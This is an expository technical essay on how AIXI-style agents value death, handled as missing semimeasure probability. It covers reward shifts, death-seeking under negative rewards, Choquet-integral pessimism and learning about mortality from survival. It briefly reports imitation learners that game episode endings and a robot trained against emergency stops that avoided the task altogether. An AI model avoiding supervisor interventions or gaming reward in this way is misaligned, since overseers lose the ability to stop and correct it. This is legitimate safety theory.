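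A designer can turn rewards between 0 and 1 into penalties between −1 and 0 by subtracting 1 from each, which keeps their order, or by reversing their signs, which turns the best reward into the worst penalty. Alexander and Hutter point out that if AIμ cannot end the interaction, it behaves the same after the subtraction but generally not after the reversal. Leike and Hutter remark that when the environment is a measure, replacing every reward r by cr + d, for any real numbers c and d, doesn't change the optimal policies. However, c must be positive, since a negative c reverses the order of the rewards.

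In the perilous environment, an agent that could not die would choose action 2 for its reward of 2. Subtracting 3 from the rewards would not change that choice, but reversing their signs would make action 1 better, because −1 is better than −2. When death is possible, the agent chooses action 1 under the original rewards and action 2 after either change. After the reversal, action 1 has a value of −1 and action 2 has a value of −2/3. The agent prefers action 2, despite its larger penalty, because death is likely to end the penalties sooner.

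Alexander and Hutter study sign reversal in a setting without death, where every environment is a proper measure and rewards lie between −1 and 1. They define the dual of an environment as the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent acts as the original agent would if the sign of every reward it had received were reversed. In the dual environment, the dual agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities as the original agent does in the original environment, so its expected total reward is the original agent's with the opposite sign.

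Alexander and Hutter apply this to Legg–Hutter intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected total reward in each environment, summed with more weight on simpler environments. The shortest programs for an environment and its dual may differ in length, which would give the two environments different weights. To prevent this, Alexander and Hutter modify the programming language so that every program begins with a keyword, POS or NEG, that fixes the sign convention. Each environment then has the same weight as its dual, so an agent and its dual have opposite scores. An agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, because its expected rewards in each environment and its dual cancel out.

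The symmetry still holds if the environments can also stop. Reversing the signs of rewards does not change the probability of any percept, and death's reward of 0 is its own negative, so a policy's recursive value still changes sign. Suppose a universal agent uses a prior with this symmetry and rewards between −1 and 1. Before it receives any percepts, a policy that ignores rewards has a value of 0, the same as certain death. The best policy has a value at least that high, so the agent would not begin by preferring death to life. This argument does not cover later choices, because rewards favour some environments over their duals once they start to arrive, and a long run of punishments could push the value of living below 0.

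The sign of the rewards also affects how a program can approximate the value. Wyeth and Hutter show that when the rewards are non-negative and include 0, a program can approximate the recursive value function from below, because its estimate of the value rises as its estimates of the percept probabilities rise. If the signs are reversed, rising probabilities add penalties that lower the estimate, so in typical cases the program can approximate the value only from above.

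### Giving death its own reward

All of these effects arise because death stays at 0 while the other rewards move. A designer can avoid this by putting a death-state into the agent's model of the environment and choosing its reward, d. The agent spends a share T of the discounted future alive and the remaining 1 − T in the death-state, so the value of a policy is

V + d × (1 − T)

If the designer now adds c to every reward, including d, the value of every policy changes by cT + c(1 − T) = c, so the agent's choice no longer depends on c. This is the ordinary invariance for proper measures, and it holds only if d shifts by the same amount as the other rewards. To change a range from 0 to 1 into −1 to 0 without changing the agent's behaviour, the designer must also lower d from 0 to −1.

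Setting the death reward to d has the same effect on the agent's decisions as subtracting d from every reward in life and leaving death at 0. In the perilous environment with its original rewards, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3 + 2d/3, so the agent prefers action 2 whenever d is above 1/2. A designer who sets an explicit death reward therefore still has to decide how much survival should count.

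The same problem arises in practical reinforcement learning, where an episode may end because the agent has succeeded or failed. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines algorithms that learn by imitating an expert. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent receives a higher reward for behaviour that the classifier takes for the expert's. Earlier versions of these algorithms implicitly gave a reward of 0 after an episode ended. Some used a reward formula that is always positive, which encourages the agent to keep the episode going, while others used one that is always negative, which encourages it to finish early.

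In the simplest example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The agent can instead go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move. The rewards are about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last and almost nothing for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route totals 0.77 and the detour totals 1.06, so the agent does better by delaying the goal. A third formula allows both positive and negative rewards, but it also causes problems early in training. The classifier easily recognises an untrained agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode rather than imitate the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after the episode ends from the expert's demonstrations, instead of fixing it at 0.

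When a system learns its rewards from human preferences, the data may not determine what constant is added to them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learned score for actions that fits people's choices equally well when a constant is added to it. If engineers then use the score as a reward in tasks of varying length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to extend each finished task with endless steps that have a reward of 0, which gives the system a fixed point against which to learn the other scores.

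A designer can also attach a penalty to the event that ends an episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots that a human supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. Its training method assigns a reward of −1 to a step on which the supervisor intervenes and 0 to every other step. No reward is positive, but the robot learns to avoid being stopped because only the stop is penalized. An agent can, however, avoid termination without doing the task. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor intervened when the craft descended too quickly near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

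## Other readings of the missing probability

An agent whose rewards are all negative seeks death because its value function assigns missing probability a reward of 0. This makes sense if the missing probability is a chance of death, but it can be interpreted in other ways. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose treating the loss as ignorance instead, which can change what the agent does.

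### Programs that stop predicting

Suppose three programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far. Program P has a weight of 0.5 and predicts that the next percept will be A. Program Q has a weight of 0.25 and predicts B. Program R has the remaining 0.25, but it has entered an endless loop and predicts nothing. The mixture gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.25, so 0.25 is missing.

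Under the death interpretation, AIXI now believes that it has a 25% chance of dying. This follows if we treat each program as a hypothesis about how the world works, since no percept would arrive if R were true. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that we can also treat the mixture as a practical way of pooling predictions, without assuming that any program is true. R is then just a model that has worked so far and gives no prediction for the next percept.

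In the forum post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth argues that the points where programs stop need not have much to do with danger. A program can copy another program's predictions until a particular history appears, then stop. Specifying that history takes extra bits, so stopping has the most weight after histories that are easy to describe. If the description takes 20 extra bits, the program that stops has about a millionth of the weight of the program it copies. The agent's destruction may be one such point, because it can happen only once and is fairly easy to specify, but the millionth time step is also easy to specify and is not dangerous. Wyeth adds that AIXI could expect its own destruction without expecting its percepts to end.

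The death interpretation is even harder to apply to an approximation that we could run. A real computer can give each program only a limited time to produce its next prediction, so programs that are merely slow add to the missing probability. Wyeth suggests treating these programs, too, as making no prediction. If we interpreted their weight as a chance of death, the agent's estimated risk of dying would fall whenever it got a faster computer.

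These objections concern AIXI's beliefs, whereas the theorems about avoiding and seeking death concern AIμ, which knows its environment. If μ returns no percept a fifth of the time, the interaction actually stops a fifth of the time, and "death" is a reasonable word for that from the agent's point of view. The death interpretation also takes hypotheses at face value, as Bayesian reasoning normally does, and it needs no new decision rule, since the agent still maximises its expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter themselves call it the mainstream view. It seems sound as a description of environments that can stop. But Martin and colleagues do not argue that programs tend to stop where agents die, which we would need to show that AIXI's missing probability measures its belief about its own death.

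### Ignoring the programs that stop

If R makes no prediction, the simplest response is to leave it out. P and Q then share all the weight in their original ratio, so A has a probability of 2/3 and B has 1/3. This is roughly Solomonoff normalisation.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider this the most attractive form of normalisation, but not the only one. For example, suppose that two programs have weight 1/2 each. One predicts A with certainty, and the other gives B a probability of 0.2 and otherwise stops. The mixture gives A 0.5 and B 0.1, which normalise to 5/6 and 1/6. If we instead normalise each program before mixing, the second program predicts B with certainty, and A and B each have a probability of 1/2. Someone who wants to ignore missing probability therefore still has to decide at what stage to normalise.

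The main result in the same paper supports normalisation. It concerns endless sequences of bits in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's unnormalised mixture fails to learn this pattern in some of these sequences, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct even bit never settles at 1. The normalised mixture always learns the pattern, along with any other computable rule that correctly predicts selected bits.

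Together, these two results also count against the death interpretation. The normalised probability of the correct bit approaches 1, so the wrong bit's share of the assigned probability approaches 0. Whatever keeps the unnormalised probability of the correct bit below 1 must therefore be missing probability. At infinitely many steps, the unnormalised mixture leaves more than some fixed amount unassigned. Under the death interpretation, it would keep predicting a substantial risk of death, although the sequence never ends. This can happen only if the odd bits follow no computable rule, so the sequence as a whole lies outside the class of environments that the mixture can learn.

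In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter extend both results to a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. They consider an environment that returns the agent's last action as its percept. If an adversary chooses the actions, the probability that the unnormalised agent assigns to the whole sequence of percepts can fall towards zero. With normalisation, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. Whether something similar holds for random environments is an open problem.

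### Keeping the gap open

Another option is to leave the missing probability unassigned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes models that represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The entry compares this set to a committee whose members each hold a different opinion.

In the example with P, Q and R, the credal set contains every distribution that gives A at least 0.5 and B at least 0.25, so the probability of A ranges from 0.5 to 0.75 and that of B from 0.25 to 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter apply the same idea to whole histories. The credal set of a semimeasure, which they call its core, contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. A measure in the core may assign the probability missing after a history h to any continuation of h, but not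 to histories that begin differently.

A standard example from economics shows how this can affect decisions. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution makes both preferences rational, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires it to be less likely. An agent with a credal set can have both preferences if it judges each bet by its worst case. Red has probability 1/3, while blue's could be 0. "Not red" has probability 2/3, while "not blue" could be as low as 1/3.

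A semimeasure can express the same beliefs. Suppose a program prints "red" with probability 1/3 and "not red" with probability 2/3, and prints nothing more after "not red". The missing 2/3 can be split between blue and yellow in any way, but none of it can go to red.

### Planning for the worst case

To choose an action, an agent with a credal set needs a rule for turning many expected values into one. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a quantity f that is never negative, such as a total discounted reward, it is

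∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db

where b runs from 0 upwards. For each level b, we take the probability that f reaches at least b, and then add up these probabilities over all levels. For an ordinary probability measure, the result is the expected value. If f is 1 or 2 with equal probability, for example, it reaches every level up to 1 with certainty and every level between 1 and 2 with probability 1/2, so the integral is 1.5.

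With a semimeasure, some histories stop before f has a definite value. The Choquet integral counts such a history as reaching level b only if every possible continuation would reach b. This is equivalent to giving each stopped history the value of its worst continuation, and the integral equals the lowest expected value in the credal set. An agent that maximises the integral therefore chooses the policy with the best worst case. This is only one kind of worst-case planning. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) notes that for some other sets of distributions, no Choquet integral gives the lowest expected value.

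We can work this out for the perilous environment, where action 1 is safe and action 2 has a one-half chance of returning no percept, using the halving discount weights. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so every endless history has a total of at least 1, and the levels up to 1 contribute 1 to the integral. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a one-half chance of receiving its first reward. That reward adds 1 to the total, and the worst continuation adds another 1/2, so a total of 1.5 is then guaranteed. The levels from 1 to 1.5 therefore contribute 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A second reward arrives with probability 1/4 and raises the guaranteed total to 1.75, which contributes 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Continuing in this way gives

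1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 4/3

The same policy has a value of 2/3 under the death interpretation and 2 under normalisation, as before. The older iterative definition gives 0, because the agent has no chance of surviving forever. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 in every case, since it involves no missing probability.

| Treatment of missing probability | Value of always choosing action 2 | Better action |
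|---|---|---|
| Only endless histories count | 0 | 1 |
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Worst continuation (Choquet) | 4/3 | 2 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 2 |

An agent can lose reward by misreading the gap in either direction. If the interaction can stop, an agent that follows the Choquet value or normalisation receives 2/3 on average when it could have received 1. If the gap is only a defect in the model, and the real environment always gives a reward of 2 for action 2, an agent that treats the gap as death loses half of the available reward.

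The Choquet value also depends on which rewards are possible in principle. Wyeth and Hutter note that it exceeds 2/3 here because 0 is not a possible reward. If 0 were possible, the worst continuation would be a reward of 0 forever, so the value of action 2 would fall to 2/3 and the agent would choose action 1, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0. The value of 4/3 also assumes that the worst case can include a reward of 1 after action 2, although the environment normally gives 1 only after action 1. If the missing probability had to go to histories in which the agent keeps choosing action 2 and receiving 2, the value would be 2.

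Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't require an agent to assume the worst. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism but suggests a possible technical one. A short program can behave as expected until a simple history appears and then produce the worst possible percepts, so the universal mixture already gives some weight to the worst case. But another short program can produce the best possible percepts, so this argument supports a weighted average of the two extremes at least as well as it supports pessimism. In the perilous environment with 0 as a possible reward, the worst case for action 2 is 2/3 and the best case is 2. An agent using such an average would choose the safe action only if it gave the worst case more than three quarters of the weight.

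A commenter on the post defends a milder pessimism, arguing that an agent cannot effectively optimise what it knows nothing about. It should therefore expect about average outcomes there, which are worse than what it could achieve in situations it understands.

### When the standard value is already a worst case

Theorem 11 in Wyeth and Hutter states that the Choquet value equals the recursive value when there are finitely many possible rewards, including 0 and no negative ones. The worst continuation of any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the rewards the agent has already received.

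We can describe a standard AIXI agent whose possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 either as expecting to die with some probability and receive no more reward, or as unsure what will happen next and planning for the worst. Both descriptions imply the same choices, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which is right.

If some rewards are negative, the death interpretation and the Choquet integral give different values, because the worst continuation is then worse than no continuation. Suppose an agent has received a total of 0.4 so far, a quarter of the discount weight remains, and the lowest possible reward is −1. If the history stops there, its value is 0.4 under the death interpretation and 0.15 under the Choquet integral.

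This difference determines which goals a Choquet integral can express. Under the death interpretation, a designer can choose any continuous utility function over finite and endless histories. With a Choquet integral, the utilities of the endless histories determine those of the finite histories, because a finite history must have the same utility as its worst continuation. The integral therefore cannot represent an agent that prefers stopping to the worst possible future, or one that considers stopping worse than every possible future. The standard sum of rewards describes the first kind of agent when rewards can be negative. In the perilous environment it describes the second kind, because a reward of 1 forever is better than stopping.

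### Approximating the value from below

The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. Theorem 16 in Wyeth and Hutter covers any continuous, non-negative utility function on endless histories, provided a program can approximate the function from below. If a program can also approximate the probabilities of histories from below, then a program can approximate the Choquet value of a policy from below. The same is true of the value of the best policy if a program can approximate the environment from below.

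The guaranteed total of a history is the utility of its worst continuation. Each new percept rules out some continuations, so this total can never fall. The Choquet value is the guaranteed total at the start plus, for each possible history, the probability of reaching it times the rise in the guaranteed total at its last step. Every rise is at least 0, so better estimates of the probabilities can only raise the estimate of the value.

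This argument fails if the designer gives finite histories arbitrary utilities. The calculation then depends on the probability of stopping at a history h, which is the probability of reaching h minus the total probability of continuing beyond it. A program's estimates of both probabilities rise over time, so their difference may go up or down. Negative rewards cause the same problem under the death interpretation, because better estimates of a penalty's probability lower the estimated value.

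Approximation from below has limited practical benefit. Leike and Hutter had already shown that a program can approximate a nearly optimal version of recursive AIXI using estimates that may rise and fall before they converge. Approximation from below does not directly improve on that result, although it can help to prove that the computable variant AIXItl converges. Conditioning on new percepts also often makes approximation from below impossible, because it means dividing by a probability that is itself only an estimate. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this problem by evaluating whole policies from the start, which works because a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later, except after histories of probability zero. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper, Wyeth treats the work as one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance.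 That claim seems suitably modest, because an assumption that makes computation easier may still be false.

### Shifting the rewards again

Adding a constant c to every reward also affects the Choquet value differently. If the discount weights sum to one, the utility of every endless history rises by c, and so does the utility of the worst continuation of every stopped history. The value of every policy therefore rises by c, so the agent's choices do not change.

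The same conclusion follows from a general theorem that David Schmeidler published in 1986 and that *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) restates. The theorem identifies the properties that define a Choquet integral. One is that the integral of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their integrals if the quantities never move in opposite directions. A constant never moves, so adding it to any quantity adds that constant to the integral.

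We can also write the Choquet value in terms of a policy's expected discounted lifetime T. If V is the policy's recursive value and m is the lowest possible reward, its Choquet value is

V + m × (1 − T)

An agent would have the same value under the death interpretation if the designer set the death reward to m. For the perilous environment, V is 2/3, m is 1 and T is 1/3, which again gives 4/3.

When rewards range from −1 to 0, missing probability is the best outcome under the death interpretation but the worst for a Choquet agent. For example, an agent that receives −0.7 at every step would press a button that ends the interaction if it valued ending at 0, as the death interpretation does. A Choquet agent values ending at −1, so it would not press the button. Whatever the reward range, a Choquet agent never strictly prefers an action that is certain to end the interaction, because no action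 can have a value below m, the lowest possible reward.

Shifting the rewards does not change a normalised agent's choices either, because its probabilities sum to one. But normalisation leaves the button's value undefined, because there are no percept probabilities to rescale. The death-seeking theorem therefore depends on interpreting missing probability as death and keeping death's reward at 0.

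A Choquet agent is not especially cautious, though. It makes the same choices as an agent under the death interpretation whose rewards have been shifted so that the lowest is 0, and such an agent may accept an 80% risk of immediate death for a large enough reward. A designer who wants more caution can add a lower reward to the list of possible rewards, even if the environment never gives it. In the perilous environment, the agent chooses the safe action once the lowest possible reward is below 1/2. If actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, adding −1 to the list leads to the same choices as shifting the rewards to between 1 and 2 under the death interpretation. The agent then gives up at most half of its available expected lifetime.

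## What an agent can learn about its mortality from having survived

Whether an agent takes a risky action depends on how likely it thinks death is and how it values death. AIμ knows every risk exactly, but AIXI must estimate them from experience. Under the death interpretation, its estimate at each step is L_ξ, the semimeasure loss of its mixture. Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how this estimate changes. In a safe world, AIXI learns that it is safe. In a dangerous world, it may also come to believe that it is safe, because it never receives a percept that records its own death.

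### Survival as evidence

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it is a proper measure, so that no action ever carries a risk of death, and risky otherwise. AIXI starts with some expectation of dying, L_ξ, even in a safe environment. By Theorem 9, if the true environment μ is computable and safe, L_ξ goes to zero with probability one, whatever actions the agent takes. The proof uses on-sequence convergence, which means that the probability ξ assigns to each possible next percept approaches the probability μ assigns to it. The sum of ξ's probabilities over all percepts therefore approaches μ's sum, which is 1.

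Now let μ be risky. If μ is computable, AIXI's class also contains its normalised version, μ_norm, in which the agent cannot die. Normalisation divides every percept's probability at a step by the same total, so whichever percept the agent receives,

μ(e_t | h a_t) / μ_norm(e_t | h a_t) = 1 − L_μ(h a_t)

The right-hand side is the agent's chance, in μ, of surviving that step. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by exactly this kind of ratio, so after t steps the odds of μ against μ_norm are

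(prior weight of μ / prior weight of μ_norm) × (1 − L_1) × (1 − L_2) × … × (1 − L_t)

where L_k is the semimeasure loss of μ at step k of the agent's history. No factor is greater than 1, so the odds never rise. This is Theorem 10. The odds fall whenever the agent survives a step that was dangerous in μ, and stay level when the step was safe. Note that the content of the percept makes no difference. A flashing warning light moves these odds exactly as far as a blank screen that arrived at the same step. The only event that would favour μ is the absence of a percept, and an agent that receives no percept has nothing to update on.

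Suppose an agent gives μ and μ_norm equal weight, and the risk of death in μ is 1% at every step. The probability of surviving 100 steps in μ is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so after 100 steps the agent's belief in μ has fallen from 50% to about 27%. Its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 0.5% to 0.27%. After 500 steps, its belief in μ is below 1%, even though the actual risk is still 1% per step if μ is the true environment.

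AIXI's prior usually gives μ and μ_norm different weights. A program for μ_norm can run the program for μ and rescale the results, so for a computable μ the normalised environment needs at most a fixed number of extra bits. If it needs 20, μ starts with about a million times as much weight. At a risk of 1% per step, each bit takes about 69 survived steps to cancel, so the two environments have equal weight after about 1,380 steps. If the risk is one in a million, this takes nearly 14 million steps. μ can also start with less weight than μ_norm. If μ is a simple safe world plus a 1% chance of death, it needs extra bits to specify that chance, and its normalised version may not.

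Few agents live long enough to cancel a large handicap. The chance of surviving 1,380 steps in this environment is about one in a million, which is the factor needed to cancel the 20 bits. An agent that has received 99 percepts, the average number there, still gives μ several hundred thousand times the weight of μ_norm. In general, the probability in μ that an agent survives until the odds of μ against μ_norm fall to 1/k of their starting value is at most 1/k.

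### When the estimated risk goes up

Martin and colleagues also write, more broadly, that the agent's belief that it will survive increases over time, but Theorem 10 does not imply this. The theorem concerns the odds between one risky environment and its own normalised version, while the agent's estimated risk of dying also depends on how dangerous the risky environment is at the next step.

The ageing environment, in which the risk of death at step t is t/10, shows the difference. Let the only alternative be the safe environment from which it was built, and let the two start with equal weight:

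| Step | Risk in the ageing environment | Agent's belief in that environment | Agent's estimate of its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 47% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 34% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 60% | 13% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 80% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The agent's estimate of its chance of dying rises at first, because the risk in the ageing environment grows faster than the agent's belief that it lives there shrinks. The estimate then falls almost to zero. In the ageing environment, only about one agent in 2,800 reaches the tenth step, where it is certain to die. An agent that reaches that step estimates its chance of dying there at about one in 2,800.

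### Other agents' deaths and near misses

An agent can't observe its own death, but it can observe the deaths of others. Suppose it watches a second machine, built to the same design as itself, which engineers replace whenever it fails. The agent considers three environments. In S, these machines never fail. In R, each machine, including the agent, independently has a 1% chance of failing at every step. R_norm is the normalised version of R, so the second machine fails as often as in R but the agent never does. The agent starts with a weight of about 0.9 on S, 0.1 on R, and a millionth of R's weight on R_norm. It therefore puts its own risk of failing at about 0.1% per step.

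Then the second machine fails. This was impossible in S, so almost all of the weight moves to R, and the agent's estimate of its own risk rises to nearly 1%. The other machine's death has made the agent more cautious, which is correct if R is true.

The same evidence does not help the agent distinguish R from R_norm. The failure had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 in R and 0.01 in R_norm, so even a percept that reports a death multiplies the odds of R against R_norm by the usual 0.99. The agent could watch a thousand machines fail without any of those failures counting against the hypothesis that it alone is exempt. The prior does count against it, because a world with one exception takes extra bits to describe. With a handicap of 20 bits, the agent generalises sensibly from other machines to itself for about the first thousand steps, but after 1,380 it considers itself as likely as not to be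 the exception.

Near misses work in much the same way. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropically Blind* imagines a set of coins that kill the agent if they all come up 1. If there are two independent coins and each comes up 1 a tenth of the time, the risk is again 1% per step. The agent sees each coin come up 1 fairly often, so it can learn the two rates and multiply them. But it never sees both come up 1 on the same step. In the normalised environment it is a law that they never do, and each step the agent survives is slight evidence for that law. Another commenter replies that the inference would be no different if two 1s produced a diamond instead of a death. That is true of the evidence from steps without two 1s, but an agent can eventually see a diamond, and it can never see its own death.

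### The limit in Theorem 11

By Theorem 11, if μ is computable and risky, then ξ's semimeasure loss L_ξ goes to zero "with μ-probability 1" for any sequence of actions. The proof shows that the expected squared difference between the percept probabilities in ξ and in μ_norm, summed over all steps, is at most ln 2 × K(μ_norm), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Since this sum is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero, and so must L_ξ, because μ_norm has no semimeasure loss.

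If the risk of death is 1% at every step, the agent is certain to die eventually, so the endless histories together have μ-probability zero. That includes both those on which L_ξ vanishes and those on which it doesn't, so the theorem's "with μ-probability 1", taken literally, gives no information about this environment.

The proof does show that the limit holds with μ_norm-probability 1, because it bounds the expectation under μ by the larger expectation under μ_norm, which is still finite. If percepts arrived as they do in μ_norm, AIXI's estimate of its risk would therefore go to zero. An agent in μ cannot rule out that it is in such a world while it is alive, but almost no agent in μ lives forever, as the limit requires.

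If μ leaves some chance of living for ever, the theorem is also informative under μ. No set of histories is more probable under μ than under μ_norm, so the histories on which the estimated risk of death fails to go to zero have μ-probability zero too. An agent that lives for ever will therefore almost surely see its estimate go to zero, though it need not reject μ. For example, if the risks in μ are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is 1/2. An agent that starts with equal weights on μ and μ_norm, and survives, ends up with a belief in μ of about one third. Its estimated risk still goes to zero because the risk in μ does.

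The bound barely constrains what agents with ordinary lifespans believe about their mortality. If an agent in the 1% environment estimates its risk correctly at every step, its squared difference from μ_norm is at most 0.0001 per step. It begins 100 steps on average before it dies, so its expected total is at most 0.01. If the shortest program for μ_norm is 100 bits long, the theorem's bound is about 69. A mortal agent could therefore be right about its mortality throughout its life without coming near the bound.

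Martin and colleagues add that the proof relies on AIXI's simplicity prior and so does not cover AIξ in general. But the same kind of bound holds for any Bayesian mixture that gives μ_norm a positive prior weight w, with ln(1/w) in place of ln 2 × K(μ_norm). The class must therefore contain μ_norm. If every candidate in an agent's class carries at least a 1% risk of death at every step, the agent's estimate of that risk can never fall below 1%, however long it survives. A designer could use such a class to keep an agent cautious, but the agent would never learn that a safe environment is safe.

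### Normalising is different from conditioning on survival

μ_norm is generally a different distribution from μ conditioned on survival, so these results do not show that AIXI comes to believe whatever is true of the histories on which it survives.

Suppose that the first percept is A or B, each with probability 1/2 and with no risk of death. After A the agent is safe forever, but after B it has a 1/2 chance of dying at each later step. Normalisation rescales each step separately. The first step has no missing probability, so μ_norm still gives A and B probability 1/2 each, and it makes the steps after B safe. Conditioning on survival, however, changes the probability of a percept according to the risk of death that follows it. After B, the agent has only a 1 in 512 chance of receiving nine more percepts, so given that it receives ten in total, the probability that the first was B is 1/513.

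Suppose B means that the agent is sent across a minefield. An agent whose belief is μ conditioned on long survival expects not to be sent. An agent that believes μ_norm thinks it has an even chance of being sent, and expects to cross unharmed. AIXI moves towards the second belief, but only after it has seen B and survived. If the history begins with A, every later survival probability in μ is 1, so the agent can survive a million steps without changing its estimate of how dangerous the minefield is.

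### The cliff

The agent's own choices can keep it away from evidence in the same way. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent can either take a safe action, which always returns the same percept, or jump off a cliff, which kills it at once. They suppose that AIXI never jumps. Its history then contains only safe steps, all the survival probabilities are 1, and its odds between this environment and one in which jumping is harmless never change.

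AIXI becomes certain that it will live for ever, but it still believes that it might die if it jumped off the cliff. These beliefs are consistent because the first is a prediction about the actions it actually takes. Martin and colleagues distinguish learning that it will live for ever from learning that it is immortal, which AIXI can become sure of only by taking risks and surviving them. The agents that lose their fear of a danger are therefore those most exposed to it, while an agent that keeps away from the cliff retains a more accurate view of the danger.

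The example needs two small repairs. The harmless alternative has to be a proper measure that agrees with μ until the agent jumps, because normalisation is undefined after a jump that is certain to be fatal. The example also has to assume that AIXI refuses to jump, since Theorem 7 covers only AIμ and AIXI may be unsure whether the jump is fatal. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.3 for ever, and a harmless jump would lead to a reward of 1 for ever. If AIXI's belief that the jump is harmless is 0.2, jumping has a value of 0.2, so AIXI stays and never learns whether the jump is fatal. If its belief is 0.4, it jumps, and if μ is true it dies. Whether AIXI jumps is a question of exploration, which Theorems 9 to 11 don't settle.

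### Should survival count as evidence?

Martin and colleagues attribute their result to an observation selection effect. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), uses this term for biases that arise because there must be an observer to have the data. It starts with a simpler kind of bias. A catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no evidence about smaller fish if your net can't hold them. An agent's survival seems to be subject to a similar bias, since no agent can observe that it has died, so one might conclude that AIXI should ignore it.

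If AIXI conditioned on its own survival, it would score each environment by the probability of the percepts received, given that some percept arrived at each step. For μ, that conditional probability is the probability under μ_norm, so μ and μ_norm would always fit equally well. An agent that started at even odds between them would still be at even odds after surviving a million steps.

A similar dispute exists over risks to humanity. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we underestimate catastrophes that could have prevented our existence, because we can only look back on a past that we survived. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is

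PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times what the record would suggest. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and for events that would certainly have killed everyone, they hold that the historical record should give us no confidence. They apply this to an argument by the physicists Hut and Rees that particle accelerators could not trigger a collapse of the vacuum, since cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon with higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues hold that the Earth's survival offers no reassurance, because nobody would be left to observe a collapse.

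Death by semimeasure loss is an event with Q = 0, so on this view AIXI's growing confidence would be unjustified. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the view is mistaken. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence. Long survival is much more probable if fatal events are rare, so it is evidence that they are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row is evidence that a coin is biased towards tails.

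If P is 1/2, survivors should expect to find an eruption in about one period out of eleven, which is lower than P by the factor of 5.5. It does not follow that survivors who find one in eleven should estimate P at 1/2. We can check this with a record of 110 periods and ten eruptions, comparing P = 1/2 with P = 1/11 and measuring evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Life's survival through all 110 periods favours the lower value by 81.3 bits. Given survival, the number of eruptions favours the higher value by 19.7 bits. Together they favour the lower value by about 62 bits, so the observed frequency is a good guide to P. Thomas calls estimating P at 1/2 a form of base-rate neglect, because it uses the number of eruptions but leaves out the evidence from survival.

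Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's record and whose existence never depended on the Earth's survival. Jill should clearly treat that survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, an Earthling, knows the same facts about eruptions and survivors. He differs only in knowing that he is Jack and not Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so the two should reach the same estimate of the risk.

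The fishing net example doesn't refute this, because the size of the holes may be informative. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, large holes are a sign that there are no small fish. Bostrom adds a similar condition in his discussion of life on other planets. The existence of intelligent life on Earth isn't evidence about whether such life is common, provided it would have evolved somewhere in either case. But if a hypothesis makes it unlikely that any observers would exist, our existence is evidence against it.

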